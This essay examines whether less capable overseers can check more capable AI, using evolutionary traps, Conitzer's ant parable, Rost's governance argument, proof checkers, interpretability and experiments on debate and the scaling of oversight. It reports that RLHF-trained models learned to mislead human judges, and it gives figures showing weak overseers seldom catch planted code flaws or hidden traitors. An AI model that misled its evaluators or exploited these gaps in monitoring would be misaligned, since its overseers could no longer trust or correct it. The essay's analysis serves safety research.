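Animals judge most things by signs. A mayfly can't test whether a surface is a good place for eggs, so it looks for the polarised light that water reflects. This worked well until people built roads and glass buildings, some of which polarise light more strongly than a stream does. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes how aquatic insects lay eggs on these surfaces, where the eggs die.

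Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. Natural selection gave the animal a rule that linked a sign to something good, and then the environment changed faster than the rule could. Seabirds swallow floating plastic because they can't tell it from plankton, according to *Evolution of the polycrisis*. Other animals can also be part of the misleading sign. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* reports that young reef fish settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults of their species were living there. An animal may escape a trap by learning, but *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that some traps involve a choice the animal makes only once, so it has no chance to learn.

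A more able agent can ruin a less able one's checks without trying to, by changing the world for its own purposes. Cuckoo chicks evolved to exploit their hosts, but people build roads for travel and fool mayflies by accident.

People also judge work by signs of effort. A clear, confident report with plenty of references used to be decent evidence that its writer had done the work, because faking one took almost as much effort as writing an honest one. AI can produce a report like that without doing the work. Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues tested a version of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models to produce answers that people approve of, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong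 answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 on computer programs.

A mayfly never discovers that its eggs died, whereas the researchers could measure how badly people were doing and warn others. This is a large advantage, but people have it only when somebody knows the correct answers, as the researchers did.

### Instructions from ants

A less able agent may not know what to ask for, even if its orders are always obeyed. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this problem by imagining that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and that the humans do what ants would want by the ants' own concepts. He tells the story in seven fictional memoirs, each with different rules for the humans.

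| What the humans may do for the ants | What happens |
|---|---|
| Familiar jobs, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | The humans never study disease and are helpless when an epidemic comes |
| Anything that lets them enjoy killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to ant colonies, so that they can kill them |
| Study freely, but help only in the old ways | They identify the deadly fungus, and do nothing about it |
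| Give information only | They tell ants where food is, but can't explain infection |
| Act on their own theories, in ways that ants could recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not develop an antifungal |
| Anything that leaves the anthill unchanged | They colonise the galaxy to protect the ants, which stay on Earth and know nothing about it |
| Whatever ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council guesses, and has engineers build spaceships to carry ants at nearly the speed of light |

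The anteater farms are the most alarming case. The ants could never have foreseen them, and nobody could explain them to the ants even afterwards, because ants have no concept of a farm. By contrast, the usual examples of badly chosen goals for AI have flaws that are obvious in hindsight. The difficulty with the spaceships is that an ant that understood relativity would be so unlike an ant that there may be no fact about what it would want. The council may then end up following its own opinion of what is good for ants.

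Most of the other stories are less frightening. In those where the humans may only do familiar jobs, give information or lead sick ants away, they help the ants less than they could but don't make them worse off. A less able agent could therefore keep its instructions narrow and accept missing most of the benefits. This works only if the more able agent obeys, which Conitzer assumes for the sake of argument.

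His choice of ants also assumes a hopeless gap in ability, as he acknowledges. He suggests that many researchers working on making AI follow human wishes have a different kind of system in mind, such as one that is vastly better than people at some things but still worse at others. He finds it less plausible that AI will end up only a little beyond what a talented person could understand after a lifetime of study, partly because people still find quantum physics deeply unintuitive a century after its discovery. But physicists can calculate with quantum mechanics, test its predictions and build lasers without grasping it intuitively, while ants have no comparable way to deal with what they can't picture.

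### What a goldfish lacks

In a passage that Vinding quotes, the economist Robin Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. He was responding to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. A mind's ability to understand the general nature of another depends on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds. People can draw on computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour, so they can understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

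The writer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding also quotes, applies this to an extreme case, a computer that surrounds a star and uses all its energy. We can calculate an upper limit on how much computing it could do. If there were one around the Sun and another around the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, one would have to wait at least 8.4 years for the other to answer a question, however intelligent they were. Naam expects that parts of such a system would compete for its limited resources, and that we could use game theory to learn something about how.

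Hanson's argument is a good reply to the claim that AI would be wholly beyond our understanding, but it is less useful to an overseer, who usually has to judge a particular act. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that the best program will beat them and that its bishops will stay on their own colours, but they still can't tell whether its last move was a mistake. Hanson's argument is about the general nature of minds, and premise 4 could be false at that level and still be true of most of the decisions that matter.

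However, abstract thought also lets people write down what counts as a good result and invent ways to test for it. These tests may work even when people don't understand how the result came about.

### Checks that fail together

Governments already rely on people who know much more than the public does. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that this works only because rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, and that political theory has rarely examined this assumption because it has always been true.

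Rost's example is the central bank. Most politicians know much less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can still hold the bank to account because it publishes its minutes, its head has to answer questions from the legislature, and the government can eventually appoint a new head. A legislator with a few staff economists can see whether inflation is on target and whether the head's answers make sense. If the minutes are vague, the questioning may still expose a bad decision.

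Rost thinks all three checks would weaken at once if an AI were far more able than its overseers, because each depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate what they see. Suppose each check misses one serious abuse in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same abuse only one time in 125 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same abuses, because the overseers don't understand the issues involved, the three together still miss one in five.

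Rost distinguishes two reasons why people may be unable to follow a system's reasoning. The first is opacity, where we could understand the reasoning if we could see it. COMPAS, a program that some American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a simple statistical model, but it is opaque because its developer keeps it secret. The second reason is incomprehensibility, where we couldn't follow the reasoning even with full access. Rost expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible because its advantage would come from thinking that humans can't do, and it would lose that advantage if it had to reason in ways we can follow.

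That last step is doubtful. Even if an AI were better than people at finding good ideas, people could still follow those ideas once they saw them. Rost's argument applies only to decisions that rest on reasoning nobody can follow even when the AI explains it as clearly as possible. We don't know how many decisions are like that, but certainly not all of them are.

### Finding an answer and checking it

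Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but checking that 83 and 97 do takes one multiplication. Many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find, including most puzzles and a large part of mathematics. For these problems, an overseer can be much less able than whoever found the solution.

The most striking examples are recent proofs by AI. In Lean, a computer language for mathematics, every step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks each step. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), a Lean version of the proof existed a day after the models found it. The checking program could never have found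 the proof and cannot judge why it matters, but it can reject a false step by even the most capable model. Premise 4 is therefore false for this kind of work, however large the gap in ability.

A person still has to read what a computer-checked proof proves. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* on OpenAI's computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Two months later, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* about a heavily AI-assisted proof that this can happen with no outside force. A checker accepts both, and a reader has to understand the statements to see that they are different theorems. Much work also comes without a version that a computer can check. According to the Xena Project's *…and the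 proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 had such a version. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

Outside mathematics, experiments can partly take the place of a proof checker. Like the vaccinated horse, a vaccinated person cannot tell whether they would have fallen ill without the vaccine. People solved this by vaccinating one large group, leaving a similar group unvaccinated and counting the cases in each. They did not need to understand how the vaccine worked, so they could test a vaccine designed by an AI in the same way.

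### Looking inside the model

People can record every number inside an AI model as it works, whereas a horse could not examine its owner's brain. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers mean. If they succeed, they will reduce what Rost calls opacity, but reasoning beyond human understanding would remain incomprehensible.

Efforts to understand AI models by examining their internal workings have so far partly succeeded. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus away from fully explaining neural networks because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to get. Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text is going better, and Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors that run on its products. Lindsey's team does not think the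 tools are reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence.

Even a perfect translation would not show an overseer whether the model is correct. It might show that the model recommends a new alloy because it predicts that the metal will resist corrosion, and that it has no hidden motive. The overseer would know that the model was honest, but would still have to find out whether the alloy resists corrosion.

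### Weaker judges of stronger models

People can also use other AI systems to help with checking, since these can read a million lines of code without tiring. In a debate, for example, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker model or a person decides which answer is right. Judging which argument holds up against criticism should be easier than working out the answer alone.

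Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without one. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. The debaters' main advantage over the human judges was having the text, which they could quote, so the task was more like judging someone with more information than judging someone with much greater ability.

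Debate has helped less when the judge has the same information as the debaters but less ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on several kinds of question. Debate again helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as on mathematics and logic questions, the results were mixed, and sometimes the judge did as well answering alone.

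In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues measured how success depends on the size of the gap. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, based on how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. If oversight were simply a contest that followed these ratings, a weaker overseer would succeed with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

This gives 50% for equal models, 36% for a gap of 100 points, 24% for 200, 9% for 400 and 1% for 800. Real tasks can be easier or harder for the overseer than the ratings suggest, so the team had models of different strengths play four games against each other and fitted curves to the results. These are the estimated success rates when the strongest system is 400 points above the overseer:

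| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate, with the overseer arguing for the true answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about exposing a hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| A simulated wargame | 9.4% |

Having the truth on its side helped the overseer a great deal in debate, but it still lost nearly half the time. In the other games, it did hardly better than the ratings alone would predict. Its success rates fell further against stronger systems. The models in all three studies are now old. Today's judges are much better, but so are the models they would have to judge.

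The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Whether a chain helps depends on how well each overseer does against its equals. If the task gives the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, it succeeds half the time against a model 400 points stronger. With one extra model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Four steps of 100 points succeed only 52% of the time, because there are more chances to fail. If the task gives the overseer no advantage, adding steps lowers the success rate from 9% with one step of 400 points to 6% with two steps of 200 and 2% with four steps of 100.

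These calculations assume that the steps are independent. Models trained on similar data may share blind spots, so several AI judges could miss the same flaw for the same reason. Rost's three checks on the central bank could all fail together in a similar way. Rost leaves open whether several very capable systems with different goals could keep one another in check.

### Work that is still hard to check

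It is hard to show that something is absent. Someone checking a program has to rule out every possible flaw, while someone sabotaging it needs to plant only one. This helps explain the 10% success rate in the game about flawed programs. A proof can sometimes show that a program meets its specification, but someone has to write a specification that covers everything that matters.

Showing that failures are rare takes many tests. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, an overseer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both.

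For some work, people disagree about what a good result would be. Even if every reader found an AI's draft constitution clear and sensible, they would have no correct answer to compare it with. Plans for making a more powerful AI safe are also hard to check, because experts disagree about which would work and the decisive test would be to build the AI. If an AI helps choose the measure of success, its overseers must also judge that measure, which Rost thinks may require abilities they lack.

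Other results come too late or can't be compared with anything. If a country followed an AI's economic advice for thirty years and prospered, nobody could be sure that it would have done worse without the advice. Testing such advice the way vaccines are tested would require many similar cases, including some where the advice wasn't followed, and there is only one world economy. In such decisions, people are closer to the animal that chooses a place for its eggs once in its life.
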